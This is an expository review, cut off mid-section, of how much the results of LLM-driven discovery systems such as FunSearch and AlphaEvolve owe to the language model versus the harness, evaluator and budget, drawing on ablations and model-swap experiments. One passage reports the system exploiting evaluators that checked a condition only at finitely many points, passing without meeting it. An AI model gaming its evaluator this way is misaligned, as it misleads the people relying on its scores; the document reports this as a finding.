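# How far the results of AI discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on the language model inside them

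## How these systems work and what dependence on the model means

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for new algorithms and mathematical constructions. In both, a language model writes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model uses the best ones to write more. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch in December 2023 and applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second system in May 2025 and reported, among other results, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's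 1969 algorithm needs. Open-source systems of the same type, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, came out soon afterwards.

In hybrid discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs or proofs, an automatic test evaluates them, and a search program selects what to try next. Language models have improved quickly since 2023. Whether these systems improve at the same rate depends on how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the rest of the system.

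### The search loop

Online bin packing makes a good example because FunSearch worked on it and the programs are short. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common approach gives every bin a priority score and puts the item into the bin with the highest. The traditional rule called best fit prefers the bin with the least room in which the item still fits. In Python it takes one line, where `bins` lists the room left in each bin:

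```
def priority(item, bins):
    return -(bins - item)
```

FunSearch started from the best-fit heuristic. A person supplies this starting program and an evaluator, an automatic test that runs a program and returns a score. For bin packing, the evaluator packs practice instances according to the priority function and counts the bins used. The person usually also writes a skeleton, the fixed code around the function, so that the search changes only the function itself.

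In each round of the loop that follows, the search program picks two earlier programs from its store, favouring high scorers, and sorts them by score. It pastes them into a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by the heading of an empty function, `priority_v2`. The bin packing prompt in *QUBE* (2024), a later system of the same type, has this form too, with a short description of the problem at the top and an instruction to complete the last function and output nothing else. The language model fills in the empty function, and the result is one proposal. The evaluator runs the proposal on the practice instances, and the system discards it if it crashes or exceeds its time or memory limits. Otherwise the system stores it with its score, and it can be used in later prompts. A run is one complete search, from the starting program to the end of the budget.

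FunSearch does not simply pick the two best programs each time, since a search that does so tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. It keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island. Within an island it groups programs that score identically on every test input, and chooses group *i* with probability

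P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature". A low T concentrates the choice on the top groups and a high T spreads it out. T falls as the island fills up and then jumps back, so the search alternates between refining its best programs and trying others.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, took apart one of the rules that came out of this process. FunSearch had evolved it for bins of capacity 150 and items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. The program is a ladder of eleven if-statements, but its behaviour comes down to two thresholds. Rewritten in the style of the starting program, it is roughly this:

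```
def priority(item, bins):
    gap = bins - item
    return np.where(gap <= 7, 100 - gap,
           np.where(gap > 21, 1, -2))
```

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and the available bins have room for 55, 110 and 150 (the last one is empty). Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill because every item is at least 20. The evolved rule gives the first bin a score of −2 and the other two a score of 1. The tie goes to the earlier bin, which still has a usable 70 after the item is placed. The evolved rule closes a bin to further items only when little space is wasted. On standard test sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum. FunSearch's evolved heuristic cut the excess from best fit's 5.81% to 5.30% on the set with the fewest items, and from 4.94% to 2.47% on the set with the most.

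AlphaEvolve runs the same loop as FunSearch but can change hundreds of lines across a file, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of a single function. Its language model selects a passage of code and writes the replacement. The prompt can include instructions, equations and research papers, along with the scores of earlier programs. One application was a two-dimensional variant of bin packing, in which Google's data centres assign computing jobs to machines that can run out of either processor time or memory. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a scoring function of a few lines that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

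For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can. One slow call to the language model then leads to millions of quick trials by ordinary computation. A good part of the searching in such a run therefore involves no language model, which matters when judging how much credit the model deserves for the result.

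### Where a result can come from

The underlying model is the general language model that writes the proposals. The harness is everything else apart from the evaluator: the prompts, the store of past programs, the selection rules and the budget. Counting the budget separately helps because two groups can run the same software with very different budgets. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner but needed more model calls in total to do so.

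The evaluator also shapes the results. In one geometry problem, about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues found that a continuous score based on distances worked better than the obvious count of touching cylinders, presumably because it gives credit for getting closer. They also found the system exploiting evaluators that checked a condition only at a finite set of points, since a program could pass without satisfying the condition between them. The bin packing rule above reflects its evaluator too. FunSearch evolved it on instances of 120 items, and Herrmann and Pallez found that it does worse than plain best fit on instances with fewer than 90.

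The results also depend on the person who frames the problem. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry, in a plane of q² points. Without hints, it found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). They then added a sentence to the prompt to say that about q² − q^(3/2) was possible, which is a much larger saving, and changed nothing else. AlphaEvolve soon found sets of nearly that quality and eventually matched the figure.

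Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested search methods on a problem from Fourier analysis where lower values are better. AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method they tried reached the same value. They then restated the problem so that the programs searched over a larger class of functions, and all the methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This restatement, made by people, improved the bound far more than the search had. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. All three runs with expert hints in the prompt reached the best value, compared with one of three runs with a bare description. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but a comparison between two systems that ignores such differences in wording could easily credit the wrong component.

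The division of labour has changed little so far. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve as a service, provides the models, the program store and the component that builds prompts, while the customer supplies the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, likewise leaves the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret the output and prove any general results.

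### Trading quality against quantity

A weak model with many attempts can sometimes match a strong model with few. The simplest way to see this is to suppose that each proposal succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All N proposals fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A hypothetical model that succeeds once in a million proposals has about an 86% chance of at least one success in two million proposals. One that succeeds once in a thousand has the same chance with two thousand. When the success rate per proposal, p, is small, the chance of at least one success in N proposals is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so only the product pN matters, and it is 2 in both cases.

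If each proposal independently succeeds with probability p, an 86% chance of at least one success takes about 2/p proposals. If each proposal costs c, the total cost is about 2c/p, so a model that costs twenty times as much per proposal is cheaper overall only if its success rate is more than twenty times as high. On one fairly easy problem, an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. The expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written, so the cheap model cost less overall. They add that the ratio of calls tends to grow on harder problems. If p is zero for the weaker model, more attempts won't help.

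The cost c also includes running the evaluator. Better proposals reduce this part of the cost because fewer of them need testing, a saving that the model's price doesn't include. Scoring a bin packing rule is quick, so FunSearch could use on the order of a million proposals. The system built by Novikov and colleagues needs only thousands, so they could spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single proposal. At that rate, testing a million proposals would take 100 million hours of computing.

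The formula describes independent sampling, in which the model generates each solution from the task description alone. Even then, it can overestimate success when p is an average over different problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. The formula predicts that with ten tries per problem it will solve 96% of the problems. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

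The system also has to recognise a correct answer when the model produces one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But choosing the most common answer, which is one option when there is no answer key, levels off near 43% on the same benchmark, according to Iyengar. Hybrid discovery systems can benefit from so many attempts in large part because they can score each one without guessing, for example by counting the bins a packing method uses.

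More importantly, real searches build on earlier proposals, so p changes during a run, unlike in the formula. If an improvement needs two separate edits, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of writing each, independent sampling has to produce both in one proposal, which takes a million proposals on average. But if the evaluator gives a better score to a program with only the first edit, the harness stores that program and shows it to the model again, and the same model needs only about two thousand proposals on average. This reduction depends on the evaluator rewarding the first edit alone, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues list a graded score, rather than a bare pass or fail, among the conditions under which FunSearch works best. If the store instead fills up with programs that don't lead to improvements, p drops, and the rest of the budget is unlikely to produce much.

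### What would count as dependence

The general trend is the improvement of language models over time, as measured across many kinds of task. A model swap is an experiment that replaces the underlying model with a generally stronger one while keeping the harness, evaluator and budget fixed. A discovery system's results inherit the general trend if model swaps reliably improve them and if they improve over time at the same pace as the models. They follow a separate path if the gains come mainly from the harness, the evaluator or training on the specific problem.

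That last kind of training has become more common. In *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the evaluator's scores to update the model's weights during the search, which is known as test-time training. Their trained models also did better on new instances of the same task and with other search methods. These are still improvements at one task, and they provide little evidence about whether a better general-purpose model would have helped.

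Both halves of the definition are necessary. Results can improve as language models improve even when most of the gain comes from engineers' changes to the rest of the system. Between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve the model changed, but so did the amount of code under search, the content of the prompts and the time allowed for testing, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. A stronger model also cannot improve on a solution that is already optimal. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the more than 50 mathematical problems that Novikov and colleagues gave it, and they think many of those constructions are already optimal.

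Reliability is hard to establish here because results vary greatly between runs. Only four of FunSearch's 140 runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem found the 512-point set. If two models both had that success rate and each were run once, both would fail about 94% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, only one would succeed, and it would look better by luck.

People who work on these systems hold three views of the matter:

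- Results rise with the underlying model, so that, as Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, predicted and Novikov and colleagues later reported for AlphaEvolve, better language models make for better discoveries.
- Search and automatic scoring do most of the work, and the model mainly supplies varied, valid programs with an occasional good idea, which fits Romera-Paredes and colleagues' observation that their results were not very sensitive to the choice of model.
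- Improving a solution step by step is a skill of its own, which a model's general ability predicts only in part, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, argue from model swaps across 15 models.

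## The view that results rise with the underlying model

In the white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues report that the system performs "increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves". Their table comparing it with FunSearch lists "small LLMs used; no benefit from larger" for FunSearch and "benefits from SOTA [state-of-the-art] LLMs" for AlphaEvolve. In the May 2025 announcement, they said they expected AlphaEvolve to keep improving along with language models, especially as the models got better at coding.

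The two table entries differ even though both systems run the same basic loop. FunSearch used relatively small models trained only on code. Novikov and colleagues point to the larger role that AlphaEvolve gives its model, which receives more context before each proposal and can change more of the program. On this view, a stronger model improves results as long as the harness can use its extra abilities, most of which are not needed when the model writes only one short function.

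### How a stronger model can help

A stronger model can make better use of AlphaEvolve's longer prompts. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version that classifies 79.6% of images correctly and a current version that reaches 86.2%. The model's reply begins with a diagnosis: the network is too small, and a larger one will need protection against overfitting, which means fitting the training images too closely. The reply then lists edits to several parts of the file. One of them comes down to this:

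```
- return optax.adam(learning_rate)
+ return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

Adam is a standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training, and AdamW is a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. To propose the change, a model needs information about AdamW and what it is good for. It also has to copy the old line exactly, because the harness searches for that text to find where to make the edit.

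Some of AlphaEvolve's edits to a program for finding matrix multiplication methods depended on one another. A method for multiplying two matrices corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms. Each term requires one multiplication, so a shorter sum gives a faster method. The starting program searched for short sums by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce an error called the loss. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote the starting values, the optimiser, the loss and the list of settings to try. One new part of the loss pulled the numbers towards multiples of one half, which helps because the evaluator rounds them before checking that the sum is exact. That part needed a weight to set how much it counted, so the list of settings had to change as well.

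A simple calculation suggests why stronger models have an advantage on edits that need several changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs k changes that work only together, and a model gets each one right independently with probability q. A single proposal then succeeds with probability q^k. If a stronger model raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, it succeeds 1.6 times as often on a one-part change. On a five-part change, its success rate rises more than tenfold, from about 3% to about 33%. The same difference in ability could therefore have little visible effect in FunSearch, which evolves short functions, but a large one in AlphaEvolve, which edits longer programs. The advantage shrinks if each change raises the evaluator's score on its own.

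Stronger models may also have learned more methods worth trying. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a run on circle packing with GPT-5 as the underlying model. The task is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The run reached 2.5414 after seven proposals and then stalled. At the fifteenth, the harness made a separate request for new approaches, based on the evaluator's code and the recent failures. The response suggested SLSQP, a standard routine for optimisation under constraints, and the next proposal scored 2.6095. The run eventually reached 2.636, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Runs without these requests stayed near 2.51. GPT-5 could write the SLSQP code all along but did so only after the prompt changed, so making use of the model's knowledge depended partly on the harness.

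A search should need fewer proposals if they are better. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer than FunSearch, and some later runs are shorter still. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with 150 proposals. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from customers. The retailer Coolblue reports cutting the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. The payments company Klarna reports doubling the speed of a training pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.

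These numbers fit the view but don't isolate the model's effect, since the problems, starting programs and harnesses all differ. Another customer report shows how knowledge from training can shorten a search. A group at Old Dominion University used about 500 evaluations to look for programs that describe how death rates rise with age. AlphaEvolve arrived at the Kannisto model, a formula published in the 1990s, and the group says it did so without prior knowledge of that literature. The prompt may have contained none of it, but a general language model has very likely seen the formula in its training data, and recalling it is much easier than discovering it.

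### Fast and strong models in one run

The version of AlphaEvolve in the white paper split its requests between two Google models of the same generation, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash responds faster, so it produces more proposals in the same time. Novikov and colleagues rely on Pro for occasional higher-quality suggestions that may lead to a breakthrough. Both models draw on the same program store, so if Pro writes a high-scoring program around a new idea, the harness can include that program in Flash's prompts to generate many variations. Google's commercial version kept this arrangement, using "Flash for speed, Pro for depth" (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*).

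The mixture makes the claim about models harder to interpret. At a fixed budget, moving a request from Flash to Pro yields one better proposal in place of several cheaper ones. The best mixture therefore depends on the prices and the problem, much as it did when Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one. Replacing both models with their successors would be a clearer test than changing the proportions.

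### AlphaEvolve's ablation

The direct evidence for "increasingly better" is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time and measures how much worse it gets. Novikov and colleagues did this on two tasks. The first was the search for faster matrix multiplication. The second was the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. They tested six settings on the first task and only three on the second:

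| Setting | What it changes | Matrix multiplication | Kissing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Nothing | Tested | Tested |
| No evolution | Every prompt contains the same starting program | Tested | Tested |
| No context in the prompt | The prompt has no background on the problem | Tested | Tested |
| No meta prompt evolution | The model no longer writes instructions for its own prompts | Tested | Not tested |
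| No full-file evolution | Only the loss function can change | Tested | Not tested |
| Small base LLM only | One small model replaces the mixture | Tested | Not tested |

Novikov and colleagues plot the score against the share of the computing budget spent so far, averaging each curve over all the targets in its task, such as all the matrix sizes. They ran AlphaEvolve three times with different random seeds, and shading around the curves shows the spread. The full method did best on both tasks, and they conclude that every part contributes a significant improvement, including the larger model on matrix multiplication and the evolutionary search on both tasks.

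This ablation is weak support for the view. It compares only two settings, one small model and a mixture, and showing that results get "increasingly better" would take several models of rising strength. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the small-model setting loses both the more capable model and the variety of proposals that Novikov and colleagues give as a reason for mixing models. A run with Pro alone would have helped separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include one. The scores are averages over targets, so they could hide a large gain on a few matrix sizes and none on the rest. The experiment supports the direction of the claim on one task, but it doesn't show how much the next model will improve results.

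Lange and colleagues ran a similar comparison on circle packing. They tried ShinkaEvolve with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then with a pool of models chosen at random with equal probability, and finally with a pool whose probabilities adapt during the run. In the adaptive pool, the harness raises a model's probability when its proposals improve on the programs they started from, giving disproportionate weight to large improvements. The equal pool did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, and the adaptive pool did best. Lange and colleagues call the adaptive pool's advantage over the equal pool slight in one place and significant in another. This comparison also can't separate the effect of stronger models from the effect of variety, because the pools differ from GPT-5-nano alone in both.

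Lange and colleagues let the probability of choosing each model change during a run because they expect the best model to depend on the problem and on the programs found so far. This reasoning qualifies the view that results rise with the underlying model. If one model always wrote the best proposals, the harness could use it throughout, provided cost was not a concern.

### Swapping GPT-5 for Gemini 3 Pro

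Two papers from February 2026, *AdaEvolve* and *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), come closer to a proper model swap. Each presents a new harness and compares it with the existing harnesses OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. GEPA, which was built to improve prompts, has the model reflect on earlier results and keeps a set of candidates with different strengths. Each paper tests the harnesses with both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination of model, harness and task has three runs of 100 iterations.

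The new harnesses adapt during the search. AdaEvolve tries more unusual changes when progress slows and moves effort to the populations that are improving. EvoX rewrites its own rules for choosing earlier programs. GPT-5 writes those rules in every EvoX run, including those where Gemini 3 Pro writes the proposals. This keeps the harness fixed when the underlying model changes, but the Gemini runs then depend on both models.

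If results rise with the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro should beat GPT-5, because it came out about three months later and did better on most broad benchmarks at the time. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model had the better average score. The first five rows come from the 14 tasks in EvoX, and the last comes from the 13 tasks in AdaEvolve. "Random selection" is a minimal harness that picks earlier programs at random.

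| Harness | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | GPT-5 ahead | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| GEPA | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| EvoX | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| AdaEvolve | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The generally stronger model usually gets better results, but not on every task or in every harness. Its lead is clearest in geometry, where Gemini 3 Pro had a better average than GPT-5 on every problem in every harness except GEPA. In one of these problems, the Heilbronn problem for triangles, the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem in the EvoX harness, GPT-5 averaged 0.0316 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.0359. The best Gemini run reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve's published result, while the best GPT-5 run reached 0.0339.

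EvoX also did clearly better with Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-5 at finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. The average cost was 623.69 with Gemini 3 Pro and 662.26 with GPT-5, compared with 626.24 for the best solution designed by people.

The result that most favours this view is that Gemini 3 Pro with random selection beat GPT-5 with the full EvoX harness on 7 of the 14 tasks. For the version of the Heilbronn problem in which the points can lie in any convex region, EvoX raised GPT-5's average from 0.0185 to 0.0263. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.0285 with random selection, and EvoX raised that only to 0.0287. Liu and colleagues note that strong models sometimes write proposals so good that a simple search is enough. On the other seven tasks, the better harness mattered more than the better model. In signal processing, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.5527 with random selection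 and GPT-5 scored 0.7106 with EvoX.

### Where the stronger model loses

Signal processing is also the best counterexample to a simple ranking of models, because a model's rank on this task depends on the harness around it. The task is to write a program that filters noise out of changing data without lagging behind it. GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. In the *AdaEvolve* harness, GPT-5 averaged 0.698 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.593, a gap several times the spread between runs. The order reversed with EvoX, where Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average of all, 0.7351. Liu and colleagues give two different averages for GPT-5 with EvoX, 0.7106 and 0.6580, but both are lower than Gemini's.

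The GEPA results point the same way on a larger scale, with GPT-5 winning on 10 of 14 tasks. Some of the gaps are hard to dismiss. On packing circles in a rectangle, GPT-5 averaged 2.326 with GEPA and Gemini 3 Pro 2.216, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.046. In the other harnesses, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on the same task. The reason for this reversal is unclear, but the reversal shows that swapping models in one harness is weak evidence about what the same swap would do in another.

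Other losses may be due to luck. On Prism, the task of assigning AI models to graphics processors, GPT-5 averaged 27.67 with EvoX and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 26.26. But GPT-5's lead came entirely from the best of its three runs, which scored 30.52. The other two must have averaged about 26.2.

Database transaction scheduling gives a more direct measure of the noise, because both papers tested it with OpenEvolve. Both report an average of 4,109 for Gemini 3 Pro, but for GPT-5, *AdaEvolve* reports 4,239 and Liu and colleagues report 3,860. GPT-5 therefore scores above Gemini 3 Pro in only one of the papers, even though the model, harness and task are the same. The matching Gemini scores suggest that the two papers share many of their runs. They also share a code repository, so their agreement elsewhere shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

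Sometimes a better model makes no difference to the best result. In OpenEvolve, the best circle packing in a square scored 2.5414 with either model. All three Gemini 3 Pro runs ended at that score, which is also where the AdaEvolve run had stalled before its harness prompted the model to try a new method. In the EvoX and AdaEvolve harnesses, both models reached about 2.636 in their best run. Better search raised the best score on this task and the stronger model did not, although Gemini 3 Pro had slightly higher averages in both of those harnesses.

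The differences were smaller on a test outside optimisation, ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. With 30 model calls per puzzle, Liu and colleagues report that replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy from 41% to 45% with OpenEvolve and from 48% to 51% with EvoX. In *AdaEvolve*'s own harness, accuracy rose from 49% to 50%, or about one more of the 120 puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did better in all three harnesses, but the choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model.

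A comparison of two models released three months apart can't establish how quickly results rise with general ability. The models come from different companies and differ in their training, so a gap between their results may not reflect general ability at all. Limiting each run to 100 iterations doesn't equalise cost either, because the models can differ in price and in how much text they generate per proposal.

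### Four models from 2026

*MLEvolve* (2026) compares four newer models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The system writes and improves machine-learning programs, and the test used eight tasks involving images, text and audio from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions. All four models produced competitive results in the same harness, but their strengths varied by task and type of data, and none was best on every task.

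This is evidence against a strict version of the view, in which the strongest model overall should come first on nearly every task. It is compatible with a looser version, in which a stronger model is more likely to do better but often doesn't. The four models were all among the leading ones of their time, and when models are that close, differences in training or luck can easily determine which does best on a single task. Swapping models several generations apart would be a fairer test of whether results rise with general ability, because the expected gain would be large enough to distinguish from chance variation.

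## The view that search and automatic scoring do most of the work

In 2023, before AlphaEvolve, Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that the choice of model made little difference to FunSearch's results, as long as the model had been trained on enough code. They chose a fast model over a slower, better one. In their account, the model uses little information about the problem and suggests programs that are only marginally better than the ones in the prompt. Selection then accumulates these small gains over about a million proposals. If this is right, the results are mostly due to the evaluator, the harness and the people who set up the problem.

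### FunSearch's comparison of two models

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the claim on the problem of finding large admissible sets, which is related to the cap set problem. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which every three strings satisfy a certain condition. Mathematicians can use large admissible sets to build large cap sets in many dimensions. The target, I(15,10), contains strings of length 15 with exactly 10 non-zero entries. Each choice of positions for the non-zero entries can occur only once, so a full set has 3,003 strings, the number of ways to choose 10 positions from 15.

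Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch five times with each of three sources of proposed programs. The first was Codey, a Google model with extra training on code, which they used for FunSearch's main results. The second was StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The third used no language model and changed programs at random. It inserted a new variable, computed with an operation from a fixed list that included addition and logarithms, and sometimes deleted or altered existing operations.

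Over about 2.5 million programs per run, Codey found the full set in two of its five runs and StarCoder in none. StarCoder still found sets large enough to beat the previous lower bound on cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. Random mutation did much worse, and none of its runs came within 240 strings of the full set even after more than 50 million programs.

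Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that FunSearch is robust to the choice of model as long as the model can write code well enough. How good the model must be depends on the goal. Both models tested were good enough to set a new record, but only Codey reached the best possible result.

The random mutations did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary search. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), reports exact figures that the FunSearch team gave him for Codey's best run. The starting program fell 1,161 strings short of the full set. Starting from the same program, random mutation without a language model eventually closed up to four fifths of that gap.

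Codey was far faster, though. It was 468 strings short after 840 proposals and 75 short after 88,548, while random mutation needed more than a million programs to come within 800. The mutations also relied on human knowledge, because the team had tuned them so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and it kept finding operations it had to add by hand. A language model was clearly useful here, but how much the choice of model matters is still an open question.

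Codey's best run reached the full set after 1,732,100 proposals, and about 95% of them went into finding the last 75 strings.

### What five runs can show

The difference between two successes in five runs and none in five could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model makes no difference. Two successes can fall among ten runs in 45 ways. In 10 of these both belong to Codey, and in another 10 both belong to StarCoder, so the probability is 20/45, or 0.44. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. With five runs each, three successes against none would give 0.17, and it would take four against none to get below 0.05.

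The experiment doesn't show that the models are equal either. If StarCoder's true success rate were 20%, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 0% to 52% for StarCoder and 5% to 85% for Codey, so Codey could be far better than StarCoder, about as good, or worse.

A proper test would need many more runs. If one model finds the full set in 40% of runs and another in 20%, an experiment needs about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one run costs $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware, so the whole test would cost roughly $130,000 to $220,000. On the eight-dimensional cap set problem, where 4 of 140 runs succeeded, detecting a model that doubled the success rate would take nearly 800 runs per model. Comparing average scores takes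 fewer runs, because the score of an unsuccessful run still measures how close it came.

### Removing parts of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the same task to measure what the other parts of FunSearch contribute. They ran each version five times:

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt, not two | 1 |
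| One island, not several | 0 |
| No evolution: every prompt contains only the starting program | 0 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that outputs the whole ordered list of strings | 0 |

These counts are too small to distinguish any version from the complete system. The average size of the sets is more informative. On that measure, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that removing the skeleton or the evolution made results much worse, while replacing Codey with StarCoder made them only slightly worse. FunSearch still found large sets with a single island.

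The best evidence for this view in the original FunSearch work comes from comparing the effect of removing evolution with the effect of swapping the language model. These changes aren't equivalent, because removing evolution takes away a whole component, while the swap only replaced one code model with another. The equivalent test is to remove the model altogether, and when random mutations replaced it, the results were also poor.

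### Model size in X-evolve

In *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the language model marks parts of a program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each part, and an ordinary search tries out combinations. Three parts with three alternatives each give 27 programs from one model call. One later program had 31 adjustable parts, which gives more than 600 trillion combinations.

They compared six models on a problem from information theory. A channel carries 13 symbols arranged in a circle, and noise can turn each symbol into one of its neighbours. The task is to find as many five-symbol messages as possible such that the receiver can never confuse two of them. The best known answer is 9,633 messages. Each model had three runs of up to 10,000 calls, and the table shows how many calls it needed to match that number:

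| Model | Parameters | Calls needed in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active at a time | 1,287; 2,141; 1,037 | 1,488 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 72 billion | 736; 1,211; 4,199 | 2,049 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct | 32 billion | 1,132; 503; 2,507 | 1,381 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 2,077; 456; 3,680 | 2,071 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 8 billion | Never reached | – |
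| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 147; 1,061; 1,181 | 796 |

Five of the six models succeeded in all three runs, and the smallest needed the fewest calls on average. Three runs are too few to rank the five, because Llama 3 8B needed eight times as many calls in its slowest run as in its fastest, while the highest average is only 2.6 times the lowest. A twofold advantage for the larger models could have gone unnoticed, but a tenfold one would very likely have shown up.

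Zhai and colleagues attribute the one failure to poor instruction-following. The DeepSeek model added comments when the prompt forbade them and often failed to mark adjustable parts. *X-evolve*'s harness therefore needs a model that follows instructions with at least some reliability. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar limit in a rebuilt version of FunSearch, where DeepSeek models with fewer than 14 billion parameters tended to write repetitive, low-quality programs. Both failures involve small DeepSeek models, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did well, so size alone probably doesn't set the limit.

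The change to the harness had a much larger effect than any of the successful model swaps. With Qwen2.5 72B writing the programs, the system passed 9,126 messages in fewer than 11 calls when it used adjustable parts and needed more than 2,854 calls without them. It tested a similar number of programs either way, so the saving came from replacing model calls with evaluations that take less compute. *LEVI* (2026) goes further, arguing that stronger search can substitute for a larger model.

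Small samples also limit the evidence for search. On the eight-dimensional cap set problem, Zhai and colleagues found the 512-point set in three of five runs when the harness regularly restarted its worst searches and in none of five when it didn't. If the restarts had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 17% of the time.

### Price and performance across seven models

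Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, tested seven models in a new version of FunSearch. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician, had also worked on the original. Each model had eight runs on each of three problems, with the same token budget per run. Besides eight-dimensional cap sets, the problems were:

- **Narrow admissible tuples.** Choose as many whole numbers from 0 to 5,000 as possible so that, for every prime, at least one remainder never occurs when the numbers are divided by it. Such sets help mathematicians prove results about gaps between primes.
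- **No-isosceles sets.** Choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle.

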